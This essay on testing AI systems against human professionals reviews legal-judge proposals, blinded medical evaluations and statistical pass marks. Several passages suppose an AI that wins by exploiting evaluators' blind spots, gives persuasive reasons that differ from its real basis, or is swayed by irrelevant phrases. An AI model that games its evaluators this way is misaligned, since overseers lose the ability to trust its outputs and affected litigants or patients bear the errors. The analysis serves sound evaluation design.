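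This gives Volokh a rough pass mark, though he leaves open whether a majority of the panel is enough or a larger share must agree. Ten tasks are also too few to find rare faults reliably. A program that goes badly wrong in one case in a hundred would get through ten tasks without such an error about nine times out of ten.

One of his variations tests whether a human reviewer adds anything, which neither Eliot's grid nor the citation test measures. A client could have the panel compare the program's unedited briefs with briefs that a human lawyer has edited. If the panel sees no difference, the editing may not be worth its cost. But the comparison only detects improvements that the panel notices. If the lawyer's main contribution was to remove an invented case, a panel that did not look up the citations might give her no credit for it.

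Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for a human judge to review. He would let it decide cases itself if judges almost never had to revise its drafts and its opinions persuaded a panel at least as often as human judges' opinions did. He compares this to a law firm that reviews each of an associate's drafts until it judges her able enough to be a partner, and then stops checking them.

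### Why persuasion should count

An opinion succeeds in these contests if it persuades the evaluators. Volokh chose this criterion because lawyers disagree about what makes a decision correct, fair or wise, and one lawyer may find several answers defensible. Salinas (2026) evaluates AI tutors by experts' agreement for a similar reason: a legal problem can have more than one correct solution.

An evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced her that its result was right, by whatever standard she uses. Volokh means "convinced" literally, so praising an argument as persuasive while rejecting its conclusion, as lawyers often do, would not count. If the opinion convinced her that the program decided the case correctly, Volokh asks how she could call it a bad judge. An evaluator who cares about compassion can include it in her standard, and the program can still win even if it feels no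 compassion.

From this he argues that a program able to write persuasive briefs is most of the way to being a judge. It can write the best possible opinion for each outcome and choose the outcome with the most persuasive one. In his notation, R is the set of possible results in a case, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P measures how persuasive an opinion is. The program picks the result r in R for which

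*P(M(r)) is greatest.*

Suppose a landlord sues for unpaid rent. If the program predicts that its best opinion for the landlord would persuade 60 per cent of evaluators and its best opinion for the tenant would persuade 75 per cent, the tenant wins.

An evaluator can't consistently accept an opinion and also call it wrong, but the opinion may still be wrong because she may have missed something. The formula makes this more worrying, because the program searches for whatever the panel will believe. If the evaluators all tend to miss the same kind of error, a weak argument that exploits this may score higher than a sound one. Volokh's answer is to appoint retired judges, who have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders. Their experience should help against emotional appeals, but less against a false statement in sober legal prose.

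### Errors that a persuasive opinion can hide

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, describes an answer that relied on a nonexistent paragraph of a rule. The answer's legal claim was probably also wrong, given an earlier Supreme Court decision. A judicial opinion that relied on such a paragraph could easily convince an evaluator who did not look up the rule.

For questions of fact, Volokh would score accuracy instead of persuasiveness. He would give the program and several human judges documents from a case and recordings of witnesses, some lying and some mistaken. The organisers would know the truth, perhaps from decisive evidence that came to light later, and would count how often each contestant found it. It would make sense to test the checkable parts of legal reasoning in the same way. A panel could reject an opinion, however well written, if it cited a case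 that does not exist, misquoted a source or was wrong about whether a deadline had passed.

Predictions are harder to check. Appellate judges often have to estimate how a new rule will work in practice, and Volokh concedes that a program might win because the evaluators are poor forecasters. He replies that the same weakness affects the choice of human judges, and that no better measure is available. This is a fair answer if human and AI candidates are equally good at making bad predictions sound plausible. If the program is much better at it, the contest favours the program even when its predictions are no more accurate.

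He gives a similar reply about hidden bias, that AI judges need only be as fair as human ones. Testers can also check a program for bias in a way they can't check a human judge, by giving it the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and erasing its memory of the first version in between.

Volokh accepts that unexpected glitches are probably a greater danger with AI judges than with human ones. A single program might decide a large share of a state's cases, and some irrelevant phrase might sway it every time. If litigants could run the program themselves, they could try thousands of versions of their argument until they found such a phrase. Human judges make mistakes too, but they are unlikely all to be swayed by the same few words. One of Volokh's remedies is to have several independently designed programs vote on each case.

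### Whether a better opinion is enough

Some critics object to AI judges regardless of how good their opinions are. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine discovering that the Chief Justice of the United States is a machine, and ask whether it matters. They argue that judging requires following rules, and that following a rule means more than producing the right output. A judge has to share in the social life that gives the rule its meaning, and to feel bound by it. It is hard to imagine a machine that never had a childhood doing either. *John Roberts* (2014), a blog post by a commentator on their paper, summarises their view as the claim that robots cannot be judges even if they fool everyone they meet. If that is right, no imitation test could qualify an AI judge, however strict its rules.

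Volokh answers by imagining two machines: Judge Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and keeps the one that best fits the precedents. If expert evaluators find that Robby's opinions follow the law better than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal because of how it works. His reply is strong if courts exist only to produce sound decisions. But Volokh acknowledges that some people think a person facing prison is owed a decision by another human being, and his reply won't persuade them.

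Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, legal scholars whose work Volokh discusses, raise the more practical concern that an AI judge's written reasons may not explain how it reached its decision. Volokh agrees, but he wants the program to give the most convincing justification it can, and says that human judges often don't know their real reasons either. This possible mismatch limits what a reviewer can learn from an opinion. If the program favoured one side because of an irrelevant phrase, its opinion would give a convincing reason instead, and an appeal court might find nothing to correct.

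A blind test can't measure public acceptance, because real litigants would know that a machine had decided their case. Volokh grants that public rejection might be reason enough not to use AI judges, even if the public's reasons were poor. He adds that attitudes can change quickly. In US polls, approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 per cent in 1969 to 60 per cent in 1978.

Volokh would start with arbitration, where businesses could agree in their contracts to let an AI system settle disputes. For consumer disputes, a consumer group and a business group could first agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results. He thinks the US Constitution assumes human judges, so most federal courts could not appoint an AI judge without an amendment, however well it scored.

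## Choosing the judges, the human comparators and the blinding

Eliot and Volokh both describe the kind of people a test needs, but the organisers still have to choose the individuals, and their choice may reverse the result. In June 2026, two studies compared general-purpose chatbots with OpenEvidence, an AI tool built to answer doctors' clinical questions. Vishwanath and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine*, found the general models better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, by Feng, Patel and colleagues, found OpenEvidence better on all five of its measures.

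The first study had 12 physician judges from one institution, who scored each answer separately and may have had no special knowledge of the topic. The second had 149 physicians from 36 US states, who compared answers in pairs and only in their own specialty. The studies also took their questions from different sources, one from an organisation's ChatGPT account and the other from OpenEvidence, so nobody can say how much of the reversal came from the judges. Spichak, who reported on the dispute, points out that there are few independent evaluations of either kind of tool.

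### What different judges can detect

ChatGPT once described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A clinical pharmacologist would catch this error at once, but a patient might have no reason to doubt it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), which reports the error, used 70 questions that hospital staff, nearly all doctors, had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Three judges compared the centre's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time.

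| Judge's experience | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers | Preferred the physicians' answer | Recognised ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
| 23 years, specialist | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% | 100% |

The specialist found the most errors in both sets of answers. But the judge with four years' experience found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the judge with one year did, so experience is only a rough guide to how many errors a judge will find.

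The judge's specialty matters too. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to judge every task regardless of specialty, and got many "neutral" verdicts on specialised questions. A neutral verdict may mean that the answers are equally good, or that the judge can't tell which is better.

Clients also notice how advice is given. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared forum replies from a chatbot and from physicians. Lay judges rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic and of higher quality, and the researchers found that the physicians' replies appeared more hurried. A client is the best judge of whether she understood the advice and could act on it, but usually a poor judge of whether the dose was right. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) divided the judging accordingly.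 Patient actors and specialists both rated Google's medical system AMIE on most criteria, but only specialists rated its knowledge of the illness and its prognoses.

AI judges are cheaper than any of these people, but they can share the lay judge's weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI judge marked answers to a Polish legal examination. Its marks for style were close to the human committee's, but it overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. AI judges may also favour their own work. Feng, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did, especially on accuracy, although *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports no systematic self-preference in three other models.

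### How far experts agree

Even well-chosen judges disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, physicians scoring the same answers agreed 67 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the task. In the OpenEvidence study, two physicians comparing the same answers gave scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale 74 to 77 per cent of the time. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because two people choosing scores at random would come that close 52 per cent of the time.

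Judges may agree on which answer is better but not on what is wrong with the other. Krichevsky's three judges nearly always preferred the same answer, but often disagreed about which answers contained errors. Kocaman's doctors agreed most about conciseness and least about factual accuracy, where disagreement is more worrying. When the doctors repeated their ratings two weeks later, they changed about 17 per cent of them.

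Disagreement between professionals also limits the score a system can reasonably be expected to reach on an agreement test. If two doctors make the same decision in 70 per cent of cases, a system that matches one of them in 70 per cent of cases agrees with that doctor as often as the other doctor does.

### Judges with a stake in the result

Krichevsky's judges also co-wrote the paper. The paper discloses this and defends it on the grounds that the study needed their expertise. But a judge who helped plan a study may have a view about how it should come out, and this matters more if the blinding fails.

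Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, and they compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doctors who judged the answers also worked for the company, described as employees in one passage and external contractors in another. The researchers hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and trained the doctors to guard against bias.

Those precautions are sensible, but they can't correct a bias in the criteria. One of the three was conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have done well on it because the company had trained them to be brief.

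OpenEvidence influenced the study by Feng, Patel and colleagues in a different way. The company supplied most of the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit judges and paid those who took part. Only 1.2 per cent of the physicians emailed completed the evaluation. None of the authors worked for the company, though, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

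About half of the judges had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's lead (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the others. Familiarity may therefore explain part of its success, but probably not all. A regulator could avoid the problem by having an independent body choose the questions and recruit and pay the judges.

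### Which human to beat

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the Doctorina system gave the correct diagnosis as its first choice more often than each of eight physicians did, by margins of 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each comparison covered only 28 to 30 cases, so some of that variation is probably due to chance. Even so, a vendor that hired only one physician could have reported a small lead or a very large one, depending on whom it chose.

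Feigenbaum wanted the machine to face the best practitioners in a field, while Volokh wanted it to face average ones. Job titles don't reliably show who belongs in either group. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared how often AMIE and eye doctors at three grades got their first diagnosis right. AMIE scored 83 per cent.

| Grade | Working alone | After seeing AMIE's answer |
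|---|---|---|
| Residents (in training) | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows (in advanced training) | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

The residents, the most junior group, did best. AMIE did as well as the consultants and better than the fellows. The margins of error are wide enough that the true order may be different.

The last column matters most for a decision about autonomy. If a clinic's doctors already use the system, the clinic needs to know whether the system alone does as well as a doctor using it. Here, consultants using AMIE scored four points higher than AMIE alone, but with so few cases, a gap that small could be due to chance.

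The comparators' working conditions matter as much as their ability. Krichevsky's physicians typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on each answer, which a senior physician then approved. Judges preferred their answers at least 97 per cent of the time. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT beat physicians who were replying to the public on an online forum, typically in about 52 words. The questions differed too, but an hour's work with a senior colleague's approval is a much higher standard than a short forum post.

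Forum replies may be a very low standard for comparison. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. In nine of ten areas of quality, at least 45 per cent of the ratings were negative. A system could beat such replies and still be worse than the same physicians at work.

In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians who did not know who or what had written each answer rated their peers' answers below those of every AI system tested. The researchers attribute this to busy physicians giving less complete answers to save time. If so, the test partly measured the workload of the physicians who wrote the answers.

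Pay and access to records also affect how well the human comparators perform. An unpaid volunteer has little reason to write a detailed answer. A doctor who can't open the patient's record can't check the patient's kidney function before recommending a dose. Withholding the record from both the doctor and the AI makes the comparison fair, but it then tests a job that neither would do in practice.

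### One system against three comparators

Imagine a hospital group wants an AI system to answer drug questions from its clinics without a pharmacist checking the answers. It takes 100 past questions and has clinical pharmacologists mark each answer as safe or unsafe to act on, without knowing who wrote it. The system gives 80 safe answers, and it passes if that is at most five fewer than the comparator gives.

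| Comparator | Conditions | Safe answers | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioner | 3 minutes, no patient record | 68 | Passes, 12 ahead |
| Clinical pharmacologist | 45 minutes, full record, a colleague checks | 94 | Fails, 14 behind |
| General practitioner using the system | 10 minutes, full record | 88 | Fails, 8 behind |

The system's answers are the same in every row. The right comparator is whoever would answer if the hospital did not let the system work alone. At a remote clinic at night, that may be the hurried general practitioner. In a hospital with a drug information centre, it is the pharmacologist. If the general practitioners already use the system, the last row shows what the hospital would lose by removing the practitioners.

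A vendor would prefer the first row. But 20 of the system's 100 answers are unsafe whichever comparator the hospital picks, so the hospital should probably also set a minimum safety standard that doesn't depend on how the comparator performed.

### How answers reveal their source

Krichevsky and colleagues deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair and labelled the answers A and B. The judges still recognised ChatGPT's answer in 209 of 210 attempts (see the table above). Its median answer was 186 words long, against 77 for the physicians', and the judges may have known from Ayers's study that chatbots write longer answers. Krichevsky and colleagues did not test which features gave ChatGPT away, but suggest that clinical depth and style may also have contributed.

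The preference ratings were therefore not blind in practice, and distrust of AI may have inflated the physicians' lead. That distrust can't account for the whole result, because calling insulin a painkiller is an error whether a physician or an AI does it.

Length can sway judges even if they don't identify the source. In the OpenEvidence study, Claude Opus 4.8 led on accuracy by 7 points when its answer was longer and trailed by 21 when it was shorter. The longer answers may have contained more correct information, or the judges may have mistaken length for care.

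Blinding worked much better in *The detectability paradox*, by Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026). They started with human-written medical reports in English and French. One language model extracted the clinical facts from each report, and another, Phi-4, wrote a new report from those facts. The researchers also removed the formatting. Nine judges, four physicians and five medical students, each read 50 reports per language, about half of them by Phi-4, and said which were machine-written. (The abstract calls the students residents.)

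The judges were right 60 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. A computer classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, but it had trained on 1,474 labelled reports in each language, while the judges had only instructions and basic details about each report.

The reports were unusually hard to tell apart because the human and machine versions drew on the same facts, and many of the human ones were published case reports, which are more polished than ordinary hospital notes. Some of the "human" reports in French were machine translations from English, so a judge who thought a machine had written them was partly right.

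Recognising a report's author and finding its errors are separate tasks. A doctor who knows the patient can notice a wrong dose without knowing who wrote the report. So even if doctors can't recognise machine-written reports, errors won't necessarily spread unchecked, as Rouhizadeh and colleagues worry they will.

The score also needs to be compared with chance. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and users correctly identified the sources of both answers to a question about 45 to 60 per cent of the time. This is better than chance, since flipping a coin for each answer would get both right only 25 per cent of the time.

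### Blinded and unblinded ratings of hard cases

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) had the same physicians rate AI answers with and without knowing the source. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each chose five of their own difficult cases. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence up to ten questions about each case and rated the 75 resulting answers.

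Each physician then sent the researchers five new cases and received four answers to each. Three came from the same AI systems, and a researcher trained in literature reviews wrote the fourth without using AI. The team matched the layout, length and style of all 100 answers and did not tell the physicians the source of each.

The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages. In the blinded stage, the human answers also had an overall median of 4.0, but scored significantly higher on reliability, new information and clarity.

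Knowing the source may still have made a difference, because between the stages the researchers also changed the cases and who questioned the AI, so one effect could have hidden another. They also did not report whether the physicians could guess the source in the blinded stage, which Krichevsky's experience suggests is worth checking.

The physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence than with GPT-o1, although about 65 per cent of GPT-o1's citations did not exist and OpenEvidence invented none. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was correct. A panel that rates only satisfaction can evidently miss invented sources, even when its members are qualified and the cases are their own.

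### How labels change ratings

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) gave 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists pairs of replies to letters in a newspaper advice column, with one reply in each pair by an expert and the other by GPT-4. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But in about 94 per cent of cases they preferred the reply they believed an expert had written. They rated those replies an average of 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, against 2.93 for the replies they attributed to AI.

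The clinicians' beliefs about who wrote a reply may have changed their ratings, but they may also have liked a reply first and then assumed that an expert wrote it. An experimenter has to assign the authorship labels at random to separate these explanations. In *Me vs. the machine?*, the researchers showed everyone the same ChatGPT advice, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, less authentic and lower in quality. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar effect on ratings of empathy.

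Labelling a text as AI-written does not always change its effect on readers. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. This result concerns persuasion rather than ratings of quality, which may explain the contrast with findings that labels matter. Without a label, 39 per cent of readers still assumed that a human had written the message and 31 per cent that an AI had. Many judges who see no label will therefore still have a belief about the source, which may be wrong.

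### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make the answers look alike. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. Franke Föyen and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate the column's style and then removed its bullet points. But matching the length can remove useful content. For example, a tight word limit may cut a warning that the system normally adds and the doctor leaves out, even when that warning makes the system's answer better.

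Hiding citations protects the blinding but has a similar drawback, because a doctor would use them to check the answer. Feng, Patel and colleagues hid them from two-thirds of their judges, because a system's sources and citation style can reveal which system it is. OpenEvidence led on ease of checking by 26 points among judges who saw only the text, and by 60 among those who also saw the citations. The extra lead may reflect better sources, or judges may have recognised the product.

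Organisers can go further and have an editor rewrite both answers in one style. This removes differences in tone as well as in length and layout, but the editor may correct a mistake or introduce one. The judges would then assess a text that no client will receive. A second expert could check each rewritten answer against the original, but this would take another professional's time on every case.

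Organisers can also ask the judges to guess the source, which shows whether the blinding worked. The best time to ask is after the ratings are in, because Colby's group found that judges who know about the machine start trying to unmask it. If the guesses are close to chance, the organisers can still check whether ratings follow the guesses, as the Swedish study did. If the judges are right 209 times out of 210, no later analysis can restore the blinding, and the organisers must either report the ratings as unblinded or prepare the answers again and pay for a new panel.

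## Setting the pass mark and the number of cases

The organisers should set the rule for turning the judges' verdicts into a pass or a failure before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can find a rule that the system meets. Several groups of medical researchers have taken their rule from a forecast in Turing's 1950 paper.

### The 30 per cent rule

Turing forecast that, by a certain date, average judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Later researchers have treated the corresponding error rate of at least 30 per cent as a pass mark, but Turing's standard for the game itself was how often a man imitating a woman fools the judges. If the man fools them in 40 per cent of games, the machine has to do so too.

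The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes both ways of scoring the game and a third, in which the machine must convince the judge that it is the human more often than chance. A machine that fools judges 35 per cent of the time would pass under the first rule but fail under the third. *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable. It also discusses the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which supposedly passed in 2014 by fooling 33 per cent of the judges, and objects that the trial was too small to show how an average judge would do.

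*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the 30 per cent rule to GatorTronGPT, a language model trained partly on hospital records. An endocrinologist and a cardiologist each read 60 passages from clinical notes, half written by the model and half by physicians, and labelled each one "AI" or "human".

| | AI notes identified | Human notes identified | All notes identified |
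|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 9 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
| Physician 2 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |
| Average | 36.7% | 61.7% | 49.2% |

The physicians took 63 per cent of the AI notes for human work. Because this was above the 30 per cent pass mark, Peng and colleagues reported that the model had passed the Turing test (p < 0.001). The p-value presumably compares the result with that pass mark, because the physicians' overall accuracy of 49.2 per cent is too close to 50 to differ significantly from chance.

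The physicians also took 62 per cent of the human notes for human work, which is better evidence for the model because it suggests that their labels hardly depended on who had written the note. A rule that counts only the AI notes ignores this comparison, so a physician who labelled every note "human" would let any system pass. The model's notes described invented patients, so the physicians could judge their plausibility but not their accuracy.

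Wu, Kang and colleagues (2021) used the same figure for a different kind of test, reported in *A blind randomized validated convolutional neural network for auto‐segmentation*. Before radiotherapy, a clinician outlines the area to treat on each slice of a CT scan. Wu and colleagues built software that draws these contours for rectal cancer. They showed ten clinicians 100 slices, each showing one contour by the software and one by an oncologist, in randomly assigned colours, and asked which was better for treatment. The software would pass if the clinicians preferred its contour on more than 30 per cent of slices. They preferred it on 40.5 per cent, and on 45.2 per cent when they repeated the test two weeks later.

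Wu and colleagues called this a Turing test, but it asked clinicians which contour they preferred, not which one came from the machine. A score of 50 per cent would mean that the two contours were equally popular. The pass mark was 30 per cent, so a system could lose almost seven comparisons in ten and still pass. The software passed even though the clinicians preferred the human contour both times.

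The software may still be worth using. It took 15 seconds per patient, compared with 45 to 60 minutes by hand. When the clinicians scored single contours from other patients, they found about 94 per cent of each kind usable with minor edits or none. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse contours to save that much time. How much worse should depend on the effect on patients, not on a forecast about conversation.

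### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Deep-Learning-Based Model for Cervical Cancer CTV Segmentation*, also adopted the 30 per cent threshold, attributing it to "the original Turing proposal". Nine oncologists compared the software's contours with human ones on 200 slices and preferred the software's about 54 per cent of the time in each of two rounds, well above the threshold. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the software and the human (p = 0.139 and 0.128) and concluded that the software performed "equally well or even better".

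The p-values don't support "equally well". A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a difference that matters. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026) that a result can be non-significant because the difference is negligible or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

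Suppose judges' true accuracy at identifying a legal AI system is 70 per cent, but its vendor collects only 20 judgments. At least 15 must be correct for the result to differ significantly from chance. The judges will fall short of that about 58 per cent of the time, and the vendor can then report that they "could not reliably tell" the system from a lawyer. With only 10 judgments, the vendor would be even more likely to get this result. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of scientific replication studies in *Replication of null results*. If researchers count a non-significant result as a success, they can almost always succeed by keeping the sample small.

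The mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated equivalence or claimed to have found it. In 67 per cent, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23 per cent used a suitable test with a limit fixed in advance.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

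In an equivalence test, the organisers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then try to rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, they succeed if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. In a non-inferiority test, they only have to show that the system is not worse by more than the margin.

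A preference test usually calls for non-inferiority, since a hospital has no reason to reject machine-drawn contours that clinicians prefer to human ones. An imitation test calls for equivalence with chance, because judges who are right only 20 per cent of the time can usually tell the machine from the human but label them the wrong way round.

The two contour studies show how much the choice matters. The intervals below treat each clinician's percentage as one observation. The margin of 5 percentage points either side of 50 is only an illustration, since neither group of researchers set one.

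| Study and round | Software preferred | 90% interval | 30 per cent rule | Non-inferior (interval above 45%) | Equivalent (interval within 45–55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, first | 40.5% | 36.4–44.6% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Wu and colleagues, second | 45.2% | 43.1–47.3% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Liu and colleagues, first | 54.2% | 49.9–58.4% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 53.9% | 49.4–58.4% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

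All four results pass the 30 per cent rule, but only the cervical cancer software passes the non-inferiority test. It fails the equivalence test because the oncologists may prefer it by more than the margin allows. These intervals account for differences between clinicians but not for which patients were chosen, and each comparison included only ten patients.

There is no formula for setting the margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how small a difference would still make one choose the established treatment over the new one. For radiotherapy contours, the answer might depend on how much healthy tissue the beam would hit. A margin of 5 points in clinicians' preferences is easier to measure but less informative about harm.

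### How many judgments an imitation test needs

Suppose the organisers want to show that judges identify the machine within 5 points of chance, meaning between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. They accept a 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing a system at either limit. They also want an 80 per cent chance of passing a system that judges really can't tell from a human, a probability that statisticians call power. The number of judgments they need is approximately

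*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860.*

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk. The 1.282 gives each of the two one-sided tests a 90 per cent chance of success, so that both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The two factors of 0.5 are the chances of guessing right and wrong, and 0.05 is the margin. With 860 judgments, the system passes if the judges are right between about 47.8 and 52.2 per cent of the time.

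Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts the number to about 215. A one-sided test, which only has to show that judges are right less than 55 per cent of the time, needs about 620. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (2012) notes the same reduction in medical trials.

GatorTronGPT's test had 120 judgments. Even if the physicians had been right exactly half the time, the 90 per cent interval would have run from about 42 to 58 per cent. No result from a test of that size could have shown equivalence within 5 points.

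Even 860 is a minimum, because the formula assumes that the judgments are independent. Some judges are better than others, so answers from the same judge tend to be correlated. If ten judges give 86 answers each, and the correlation between two answers from the same judge is only 0.01, the organisers need 1 + 85 × 0.01 = 1.85 times as many judgments, which means nineteen judges instead of ten. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's "average interrogator" stands for the average verdict of many judges. By that reading, two physicians are very few judges, even if they read many notes.

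A large sample doesn't help if the judges are careless. Axelsson warns that badly run trials tend to make treatments look equivalent, because poor delivery hides real differences. In an imitation test, a judge who skims the answers and guesses will be right about half the time, which is the result the vendor wants. The organisers can check for this by including some unedited chatbot answers that an attentive judge should recognise. If the judges miss those too, their failure to identify the system is weak evidence of equivalence.

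Axelsson also describes how standards can slip when each new treatment has to match only the previous one. Suppose a hospital approves any software update that scores at most 5 points below the previous version. After four updates, the software could score 20 points below the original without ever failing a test. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the same human standard.

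Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system that has a 5 per cent chance of passing when it shouldn't has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A regulator should therefore ask to see the failed attempts as well.

### Agreement beyond chance

The pass mark for an agreement test, such as the ones in Utah's prescribing pilots, depends on how often professionals disagree with each other. A system that agrees with pharmacists on 90 of 100 requests to renew a prescription is doing well if two pharmacists agree with each other on 91, but badly if they agree on 99.

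But a high percentage of agreement can be almost worthless when most cases have the same answer. Suppose pharmacists agree that 90 of 100 requests deserve approval and the other 10 don't. A system that approves every request without reading any agrees with them 90 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, if both sides kept their overall approval rates but decided independently:

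*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The system that approves everything would agree by chance on 90 per cent of the requests, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0. Here it is beside two others that also agree with the pharmacists 90 per cent of the time:

| System | Good requests approved | Bad requests refused | Agreement | Kappa |
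|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Refuses when in doubt | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0.62 |

The three systems have different kappas, but a regulator would learn more from the second and third columns because they show which mistakes each system makes. Ten bad requests are too few to estimate how often a system would catch one.

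Kappa can also measure how consistently professionals repeat their own decisions, which limits how closely a system can match them. Wu and colleagues had their ten clinicians score the same contours twice, two weeks apart, and calculated the kappa between each clinician's two sets of scores. The kappas ranged from −0.029 to 0.613, and four of the ten fell below 0.2, the lowest value Wu and colleagues considered acceptable.

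### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) shows how to turn agreement between experts into a pass mark. The test is for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three pharmacists and an AI system each decide the same 100 renewal requests. For each request, the tester checks whether the first pharmacist's decision or the system's better matches those of the other two pharmacists. Suppose they tie on 80 requests, the system matches better on 8 and the first pharmacist matches better on 12. Since ties count for both, the system does at least as well as the pharmacist on 88 per cent of requests, and she does at least as well as the system on 92 per cent.

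The tester then subtracts a margin from the pharmacist's figure, because the system is cheaper, and tests whether the system's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure. The tester repeats this for the other two pharmacists and corrects for running several tests. The system passes if its figure is still significantly higher in at least half of the three comparisons.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the system beats the first pharmacist when the margin is 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not when it is 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09). In Calderon and colleagues' own experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

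A wider margin for experts makes sense when an expert's time is expensive and a wrong label does little harm. For prescriptions it seems backwards, since the decisions that need an expert are often the most dangerous to get wrong. Calderon and colleagues do say that the consequences of mistakes should influence the margin, and that a high-stakes test could require more wins.

A system can also do well on the test by always giving the most common answer. In one dataset, experts gave 89 per cent of summaries the top score for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gave that score would pass. They correct for this by giving rare answers more weight. With 90 approvals and 10 refusals, each refusal would count nine times as much as an approval, so a system that approved everything would lose half the available weight.

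Later tests replace one human in a group with a machine and measure whether the group's members still agree as much. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a "Statistical Turing Test". The null hypothesis is that the machine differs from the humans, so a low p-value is evidence of equivalence. The model was equivalent to a human at rating films (p = 0.004), but the test didn't show equivalence at fact-checking political claims (p = 0.155).

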